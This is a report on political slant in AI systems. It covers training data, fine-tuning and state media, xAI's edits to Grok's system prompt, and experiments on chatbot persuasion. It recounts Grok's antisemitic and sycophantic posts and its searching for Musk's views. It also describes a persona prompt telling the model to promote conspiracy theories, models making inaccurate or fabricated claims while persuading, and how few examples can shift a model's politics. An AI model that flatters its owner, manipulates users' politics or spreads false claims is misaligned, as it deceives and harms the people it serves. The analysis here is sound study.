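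APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that the turn to AI, together with cuts to the teams that handle abuse, may hurt users in the Global South most. It cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's finding that the use of derogatory terms on X under Elon Musk rose by 58% for terms aimed at gay men and 62% for those aimed at transgender people. X also reinstated suspended accounts in that period, so the rise can't be attributed to staff cuts alone. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before. That could help users whose languages had no coverage, though a system can process a language without recognising its insults.

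Meta's newer error figure doesn't settle either complaint. The company says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of everything posted, whereas the earlier estimate of one or two in ten was a share of removals, so the two can't be compared directly. Out of every 100 billion items, 0.1% would be 100 million. To test the complaints, an outsider would need wrongful removals broken down by the poster's group and missed attacks broken down by the target's group. The prevalence figures may also become harder to interpret, because Meta plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content its AI systems leave up.

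## Political slant from training data and fine-tuning

The politics of Meta's moderation models come from rules that people wrote, but a language model can also lean to one side without political instructions. Commercial chatbots tend to lean left on political questionnaires, and the cause could be the pretraining text, the example answers used in fine-tuning or the preferences that a reward model learns.

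A lean from pretraining can survive the later stages. After a model has learned from example answers, a reward model scores its output and further training favours answers with high scores. Christian and colleagues give the formula that this stage approximates:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β determines how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model favours rent control in 60% of its answers and criticises it in 40%. If both kinds of answer get the same reward, the split stays at 60–40, so even-handed raters would leave the earlier lean in place. If β is 1 and critical answers get one extra point, their share rises from 40% to 64%.

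### Further training on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. The text came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sites and Reddit forums, with hateful posts filtered out. They then gave each model a 62-statement political test with scales from −10 to 10. Left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most other shifts were much smaller, and training on more text for longer did not push the models to the extremes.

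The team next trained four partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for all four. On attacks against Black people, the version trained on left-wing news scored 89.9 out of 100 and the one trained on right-wing Reddit scored 88.0. On attacks against white people, the left-wing news version scored 86.2 and the right-wing Reddit version 86.9. Left-leaning versions were also stricter with misinformation from right-wing outlets and more lenient with CNN and The New York Times, while right-leaning versions did the opposite. Many of these gaps are small, but the labels were identical, so the partisan text must have caused any real difference. A platform could therefore balance its labellers and still get a slanted classifier because of the underlying model.

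### Political text in open training sets

Feng and colleagues added partisan text on purpose. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for partisan text already in the training data of three open model families. They used language models to classify samples of English documents, leaving out code and mathematics.

| Model and training stage | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left-leaning for each right-leaning |
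|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than 90% of documents in every set were neutral. Fine-tuning data contained less political content than pretraining data, but that content was more lopsided. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles the classifier identified 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones.

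The researchers also measured each dataset's stance on eight policy issues as (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O the number opposing it. With 300 documents for a larger welfare state and 100 against, the stance would be 0.5. They then asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting guides, each in 72 versions. Across the eight issues, the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their data.

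That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation rests on eight points and the pretraining sets' stances correlate with each other at 0.96. A model would probably match a set it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't prove causation. The similarity between the sets suggests that a developer who replaces one broad web collection with another will change the strength of a model's political lean more than its direction.

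### Same base model, different fine-tuning

Comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its fine-tuned version helps show where a political lean comes from. In OLMo 3, both lean the same way, though the base model does so more weakly. Base models are hard to question because they tend to continue a text instead of answering it, so *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) put example answers in the prompt. It found that fine-tuning had a small or moderate effect on most of its seven test questions but reversed the lean on some, including one about stay-at-home parenting. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that base models moved left after fine-tuning. The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend on how it is done.

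In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular sets of example answers. WildChat consists of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, while Alpaca consists of machine-written tasks and answers. On immigration questions, WildChat raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Alpaca raised the neutral share by one point and the share of supportive answers by 15. Most of WildChat's effect appeared in the first tenth of training.

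Both datasets teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so a developer could choose between them without thinking about immigration. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers and often declined to take sides. A developer who uses those conversations therefore also adopts some of OpenAI's earlier choices.

Later training on preferences usually changed models' stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset tend to take the same stance. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, but one of the three methods they tried raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. When they built pairs of answers with clearly different values, preference training could change a model's stance, and the outcome again depended on the method.

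AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, compared two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, one fine-tuned by Meta and one with an open recipe called Tülu 3. They asked each model whether social media claims were true and varied the poster's job. Only the Tülu version's answers became more skeptical when the poster had a lower-status job, such as line cook instead of company executive. The effect was under one percentage point and concerned social class rather than political party. It also appeared in OLMo 2, which has a different base model but shares some of Tülu's fine-tuning data.

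The base OLMo 2 model favoured lower-status posters, but this changed when it was fine-tuned on example answers. Its probabilities ended up leaning slightly against those posters, although its final true-or-false verdicts were about even. An auditor who looked only at the verdicts could fairly report that fine-tuning had removed a bias.

### Why truthfulness training produced a left lean

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* found in 2024 that reward models trained only on truthfulness data mostly preferred left-leaning statements. This was surprising because plain facts should be safer than example answers and human preferences, which are bound to carry some opinions. The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements, then used them to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements that GPT-3.5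 had written on the same topics. Larger models usually had a stronger left lean.

The lean appeared even after the researchers removed the political content they found in the truthfulness data before training. They searched for it with keywords and a language model, and found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others.

A reward model's political lean could also come from writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, the model might learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word. To test for this, the researchers trained a much simpler model that uses only runs of up to three words. Its scores showed a similar lean on the dataset of machine-written facts, but had no clear relationship to the larger models' results on the other three datasets. Style may therefore explain the lean on one of the four datasets.

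The results by topic fit poorly with the explanation that the truth-trained models leaned left because the left-leaning statements were more accurate. According to the study's regression, the models' lean to the left was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, a topic with far more settled science. The same models preferred right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. Accuracy may still have played a role, since *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites evidence that Republicans and Democrats differ in how well they tell true claims from false ones. A better test would have fact-checkers rate the statements first, then compare only pairs that are equally accurate.

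The lean may have been in the models before they saw any truthfulness data. Christian and colleagues followed up this possibility without repeating the experiment. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preferences and found that the gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training, then stopped closing. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training.

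Pythia's pretraining text had 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so an inherited lean is plausible. However, Christian and colleagues measured preferences for words about achievement and relationships, which have little to do with party politics. Pythia's own political answers were also inconsistent in Ceron and colleagues' tests. Training several base models with different leanings on the same truthfulness data would show how much of the slant comes from the base model and how much from the truthfulness data.

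### State media in the training data

Governments can influence a model's training text without contacting its developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%.

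To test the effect of such text, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on three kinds of Chinese documents. After only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China "a democratic country". Unscripted state news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. The comparison helps to separate the effect of the state's scripts from that of a warmer tone that Chinese writers might generally take towards their own country.

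The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine assistants compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. A wider test covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models were more likely to describe the government favourably in the local language than in English.

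The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and language models judged those answers. The original tests used older models, but Waight and colleagues have since replicated the main audits with newer ones. Together, the evidence makes a good case that state media affects models' answers. The size of the effect on any one commercial model is unknown, because nobody outside the company can retrain the model without the state's articles.

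The problem is probably worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. It also found that outlets under editorial control accounted for 39% of state-media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Other publishers have increasingly restricted access to their work, while state outlets often leave theirs open. A developer that respects those restrictions may therefore unintentionally collect data that is friendlier to governments.

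Some developers filter out state media. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the makers of a multilingual model removed Russian state propaganda by blocking websites and applying an extra topic filter to Russian text, drawing partly on decisions by Latvia's media regulator. This is a political choice, and the developers defend it openly by citing Russian campaigns to manipulate the web. But a list of blocked sites can't catch everything. Only 12% of the Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from a known government or news site. If Russian propaganda is copied across the web in the same way, most of it would pass a filter that checks only the address.

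### How few examples it takes

Changing a finished model's politics takes far less text than pretraining does. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports that a deliberate shift takes two to three dozen question-and-answer pairs.

Fine-tuning can also shift a model's politics by accident. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. The answers used dry academic prose, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening. Another model then rated the fine-tuned models' responses on unrelated topics, such as criminal justice, on a political scale from 0 to 1. The right-leaning answers moved the average rating 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning ones moved it 0.17 to the left. Even the balanced answers moved the model somewhat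 to the right, so a dataset that looks balanced to the people who wrote it can still change a model's political position.

Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved the model 0.15 to the left. A company could easily commission such a dataset for its staff helpdesk with no political aim. But the size of these shifts depends on the test and the model. On a separate measure built from opinion surveys, the right-leaning economics answers moved the score from 0.05 to 0.01, and the left-leaning ones moved it to 0.07. The effects on Gemma 3, an open model, were also smaller.

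As a quick check before training, Graham and colleagues suggest putting five of the examples in a prompt to see whether the model's answers on other topics change. This often reveals the direction of the shift from training but understates its size, and it can miss the shift on a topic entirely.

A shift of this kind doesn't fade with time, because the model stays the same until somebody trains it again. It matters more how well the shift survives other training and hostile questions. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general helpful-assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed from the original on all ten political topics, while the right-leaning model still differed on only two. This is relevant to OLMo 3, where a sample of about 145,000 example answers included 3,289 left-leaning documents and 523 right-leaning ones. Both numbers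 are large compared with 200, but the rest of the data dilutes them far more than in the mixing experiment.

Developers can use additional training to make a political slant more persistent. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates coalition talks between political parties, fine-tuned Gemma 3 on party manifestos. The paper argues that training on example answers alone adds only a partisan style, and that the model returns to encyclopedic neutrality under pressure. It therefore added preference training that penalised neutral answers and rewarded combative ones.

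### What outsiders can find out when the data is secret

Most of these experiments depended on open data or open models, but outsiders can still test whether a commercial model was probably trained on particular text. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. These results show that the models had probably seen such text, but not how much of it the developers collected or what later training did to offset it. If a model failed to complete the phrases, that would prove little, because models don't memorise everything they learn from.

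Outsiders can also measure a slant precisely without learning its cause. In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki sent seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same claims from the same invented posters, changing only the posters' jobs. None of the models doubted posters with lower-status jobs more than those with higher-status jobs. The companies don't release the base versions of these models, so the researchers couldn't tell whether training had prevented the bias, removed it or never affected it.

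The missing evidence is in the developer's files. Filter rules and samples of the removed text would show whether filtering cut more from one political side. The instructions given to raters, and to the people or models that wrote the example answers, would show whether anyone asked for a particular stance. With saved copies of the model from each training stage, an auditor could ask each one the same political questions and find where the answers changed. Without those records, a company that ordered left-leaning example answers could look exactly like one that reused a popular dataset and never checked its politics.

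## Grok's system prompt and experiments on persuasion

A system prompt is ordinary text, so the company that writes it can publish every version, giving outsiders far more information than they usually get about training. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has repeatedly edited the prompts of its chatbot Grok and published many of them. People can use Grok privately or bring it into a public discussion on X. Musk says it is committed to "political neutrality", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

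xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, quotes a SpaceX share-offering document from May 2026 that lists the next model, Grok 5, among SpaceX's own AI applications.

### Edits that xAI had not approved

In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore all sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

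The next unapproved edit, at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, was much more visible. Someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, and for several hours Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a question about a baseball player's salary. Someone then deleted many of the replies, and xAI took more than a day to explain them.

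xAI said the edit had got around its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It did not say what had happened to the people responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. The company promised stricter checks and began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. IT-Online quotes its promise that the public could review and comment on every change. Anthropic was the only other major developer that The Verge named as publishing its prompts, in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

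The stricter checks could stop an employee acting alone. They placed no limit on what xAI itself might decide to write.

### The July instruction and the antisemitic posts

In June 2025, Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 6 July, xAI added lines to Grok's published system prompt. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* quotes one that instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

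According to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Grok's prompt already included a warning against deferring automatically to mainstream authorities or media. The new wording went further by requiring it to presume bias before reading an article. One user soon received an answer that said electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

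On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about politically incorrect claims. Willison at first thought the lines from 6 July were the most likely cause, but xAI ran ablations on the prompt and blamed three others: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to match the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply in an engaging way, like a human. The company concluded that these lines had made Grok reinforce whatever users had written earlier in a thread, including hate speech.

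Two of the three lines have no political content, so a reviewer looking for slant could easily have approved them. Outsiders could not review the lines xAI blamed, because they were missing from the prompts it had published. Outsiders also cannot check xAI's explanation without its test results, though the explanation is consistent with the company's decision to restore the permission to be politically incorrect by 15 July.

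### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that on contested subjects it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. When the news agency AFP asked which candidate it supported for mayor of New York, Grok studied the polls and then turned to Musk's posts. It noted that a proposal by Zohran Mamdani, the Democratic candidate, "could conflict with Elon's vision", SpaceDaily reports. In most of AFP's tests it did not cite Musk at all.

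xAI's prompt did not ask for this. A copy of the Grok 4 prompt that simonw (2025), Willison's GitHub account, posted on 11 July tells the model to look for sources that represent all sides of a controversy. It doesn't mention Musk. xAI's explanation was that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI. It then searched for what the company or its owner had said. Phrasing made a big difference. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, produced a longer answer with arguments on both sides.

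On 15 July, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" (Willison, 2025). Two days earlier, a developer's note in the prompt had said that a fix to the underlying model was being developed, so the new line was a workaround for something the model had learned in training.

The patch does not seem to have been enough. In November 2025, Grok told users on X that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", or questions designed to provoke such answers. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* adds that xAI had changed the published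 prompts three days earlier, and that the private chatbot said James had the better physique. The model, the prompt and the users' questions could each have contributed. But according to AllMind, the public prompt still contained a promise of a fix to the model, four months after xAI had first mentioned one.

### Whether the published prompts are complete and current

The July episode shows that xAI's published collection of prompts was incomplete in 2025. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) explains that xAI updated the collection by hand and recommends publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. Willison also relays a report that the most expensive version of Grok refused to show its instructions, but later added that a display fault might have caused this and that outsiders couldn't tell.

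404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website accidentally revealed the prompts for several characters that users could talk to. One prompt explicitly told the model to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as the idea that a secret global cabal controls the world.

By the end of May 2026 the official collection was also probably out of date. The *grok-prompts* entry on SourcePulse, a site that tracks open software projects, dated the last change to six months earlier. xAI had released new models in the meantime, and a community collection called *System Prompts Leaks* offered a prompt for one of them, Grok 4.2. xAI may have left the consumer prompts unchanged for those six months, but it had rewritten them several times in two weeks in July 2025.

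In July 2026 the company published the code of Grok Build, a programming tool, after researchers found it uploading users' entire code repositories. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that the tool's main prompt contains no demand for secrecy. However, the prompt for its sub-agents, which handle parts of a job, forbids them to reveal their instructions to users. Because the release covered a programming tool, it did little to show what the chatbot on X had been told about politics.

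### The New York Times's 41 questions

Readers cannot tell from a system prompt, even a complete one, how it will affect a chatbot's answers. The New York Times tested the effect of Grok's prompts with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters sent Grok the questions through the interface for programmers, along with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. This let them compare versions of Grok that xAI had already replaced. The analysis covered thousands of answers, according to WUSF (2025), so the reporters presumably asked each question many times. Repetition matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

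By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government or the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports the same split.

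The 11 July instructions told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. They did not mention tax or abortion policy. A reader might have guessed that Grok would move to the right, but would have had little reason to expect it to move left on social issues. Published prompts therefore need to be accompanied by tests of how they change the model's answers.

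Grok's answers to individual questions changed a great deal. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 6 July, it answered that data suggested the left was associated with "more violent incidents". This doesn't strictly contradict the June answer that had annoyed Musk, because one side could commit more attacks while the other killed more people. Choosing whether to count attacks or deaths can therefore tilt an answer without making it false. Grok also answered on 8 July that the number of genders was "potentially infinite" and on 11 July that there were scientifically only two.

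The reporters also tried the version xAI sells to businesses, which lacks the consumer instructions. The Decoder reports that its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the consumer prompt caused most of the slant in the public version, but weaker evidence that the underlying model is neutral, since commercial chatbots themselves tend to lean left on political questionnaires.

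The reporters may also have tested a less extreme version of Grok than real users saw in early July. If they worked from the published prompts, their copy lacked the lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts.

### What a prompt can change and what it leaves in place

An owner can act on a complaint quickly by changing the prompt. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. WUSF does not identify the edit that changed the answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez cautions that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the July changes.

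The answers that moved left show the limits of this method. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who told the Times, "It's not that easy to control." A short instruction acts on a model already shaped by training, and training can give a model habits that later changes do not remove, such as Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions.

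Training also determines how much damage a bad prompt can do. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who found it credulous to blame the antisemitic posts on a prompt, because small prompt edits do not make other companies' models racist. Willison replied that even if the prompt did trigger the posts, xAI must have trained Grok less carefully than its rivals train their models. Researchers could test this by giving xAI's three lines to several companies' models and comparing the replies, which would take little effort now that xAI has identified the lines.

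Businesses that build on Grok can buy the model without the consumer prompt and write their own, but they still get whatever xAI trained into it.

### Chatbots told to take a side

The Times measured Grok's answers but not their effect on readers. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing that effect. In the study, 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, each used a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not that it might be biased.

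In one task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most began by asking what the policy was, as they might with a search engine. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more favourable to policies that conservatives usually support. Their odds of a larger shift in that direction were about 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral chatbot. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot shifted in the opposite direction.

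In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds between four services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. Their splits changed most when the chatbot opposed their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
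| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

The figures are average changes in each service's share of the money. With $10 million to divide, the Democrats allocated about $570,000 less to education after a conversation that was typically five messages long. Some changes in the table are not clearly different from those seen with the neutral chatbot, but the overall pattern is.

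The slanted chatbots used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one but talked about different things. The conservative version stressed the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal version stressed education and a more equitable society. This kind of slant is hard to spot because each sentence may be reasonable. Only 54% of the people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and their opinions seem to have shifted about as much as those of the people who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out that recognising the bias gave some protection.

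The neutral chatbot, which had no political instructions, also shifted opinion. On policies that liberals usually support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, and the liberal version moved them no further. One of these policies was the Lacey Act, a wildlife protection law from 1900, and people may simply have liked it once they heard it explained. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, on one model that is now very old.

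### Larger experiments on issues and candidates

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured effects on a much larger scale. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

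When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved people by an average of 8.3 points on a scale of agreement. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. A ten-point effect means that a typical rating rises from, say, 50 to 60, not that one person in ten changed sides. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained, which would leave that rating at about 54.

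Grok 3, one of the models tested, moved people by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the most persuasive version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose the positions it argued for, so the result shows that Grok 3 can persuade people, but not that people who use Grok on X move to the right.

Adapting a chatbot's case to personal data, the subject of much public worry, added only about 0.4 points. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had fine-tuned them differently. Training a reward model to pick the most persuasive reply raised a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. A campaign with a modest budget could therefore match the earlier version of GPT-4o.

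*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences between real candidates. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 people in the United States exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The shifts in candidate preference were larger than studies typically find for video advertisements. The chatbots worked best on people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. PsyPost reports that about a third of the shift remained when the researchers contacted participants weeks later.

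*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a follow-up from June 2026, compared AI with online workers, the best performers from a persuasion contest, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. The comparison used typed conversation, which suits a system that can produce relevant facts within seconds. A debater might do better with a microphone and a live audience.

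### Persuasive arguments and false claims

In the British experiments, the models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could check was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But the models became less accurate as they made more claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

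False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real information. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims. They still misinform readers, and 19% of the claims across all the experiments were mostly inaccurate.

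Lin and colleagues told their models to stick to the facts, yet the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-wing ones. According to Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write in a commentary published alongside the study that such persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". Two campaigns could give a model matching instructions and still get arguments of unequal accuracy. The finding does not show what causes the imbalance. Training data might contain fewer accurate arguments for one side, or the candidates' own statements might differ in accuracy.

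### From changed opinions to a changed election

Vargiu and Nai point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that small shifts can matter in close races. If a million voters discussed an election with a slanted chatbot and it changed the vote of one in a hundred, those 10,000 votes would rarely decide a national election, but they could decide several tight local contests. Nobody knows whether that number of users or that rate of persuasion is realistic.

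The experiments probably overstate the second one. Participants in the candidate studies knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the British participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would choose to sustain such demanding conversations. In the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, a slanted chatbot barely moved opinion, largely because basic income seldom came up.

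Grok's public replies on X also differ from a private conversation because most people who see them did not ask the question and can only read the answer. In the British study, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. That implies an effect of about seven points for the message, which is still substantial, but the researchers had asked people to read it.

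*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. These systems contact voters first, so they depend less on people raising politics themselves. Opposing campaigns might cancel each other out, or the better-funded one might reach more people.

Researchers have measured how a biased source of information affects votes. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Economists made the estimate by comparing towns whose cable companies had added the channel with towns whose companies had not. Edits to Grok's prompt usually reach everyone at once, leaving no such comparison group.

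An experiment on a live chatbot would measure how its system prompt affects users' votes. The company would randomly assign consenting users to different prompts for the length of a campaign, record how often they discussed the election, and ask afterwards how they had voted. In the United States, researchers could check turnout against public records, but not the choice of candidate. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of one percentage point in a close race would take about 39,000 people in each of two groups. If only one user in ten discussed the election, a one-point effect on those users would average a tenth of a point across the group, and the experiment would need a hundred times as many people. Enrolling users only once they had raised the subject would avoid most of that increase. xAI could run the experiment without adding any slant by giving half the group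 the version of Grok that it already sells without the consumer prompt.

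## How chatbots are tested for political neutrality

Instructions only partly determine what a chatbot does, so researchers, journalists and AI companies also test its answers. Every test needs a definition of a neutral answer, but the testers don't agree on one. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that political scientists avoid the term "political bias" because nobody can measure bias without a well-defined neutral point.

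### Five neutral answers to one question

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether the United States should abolish the death penalty.

The chatbot could refuse to take sides. This is easy to understand and treats everyone alike if the chatbot also refuses people who ask from the opposing side. But the user learns nothing, and Fisher and colleagues warn that refusals can keep members of a minority from finding out about their rights. Responding with a related fact instead, such as the number of states that still execute people, also carries some risk, because stating current policy without comment can sound like approving of it.

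A chatbot asked about the death penalty could present both sides, with a paragraph on wrongful executions and another on justice for victims. Somebody then has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. A user who thinks all executions are murder may see the second paragraph as false balance.

A chatbot could match its answers to the evidence. If the best research showed that executions do not deter murder, the chatbot would report that, which would help opponents of the death penalty. It would have no reply to a supporter who thinks murderers deserve to die, because no study can settle whether they do.

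A tester could also request one essay in favour of abolishing the death penalty and one against, and call the chatbot neutral if both are equally good. A chatbot can pass this test and still tell everyone who asks directly that the death penalty should be abolished. This test also conflicts with matching the evidence. If the research on deterrence favours one side, the chatbot has to overstate one case or understate the other to make the essays equally convincing.

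Stray proposed a fifth definition, maximum equal approval, partly because a chatbot can mislead people using only true facts. The neutral answer is the one that wins the highest approval both sides can give at the same time. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this into a formula. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval of an answer on each side, from 0 to 1. First discard any answer that another answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The answers left over form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral one is the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. With invented figures:

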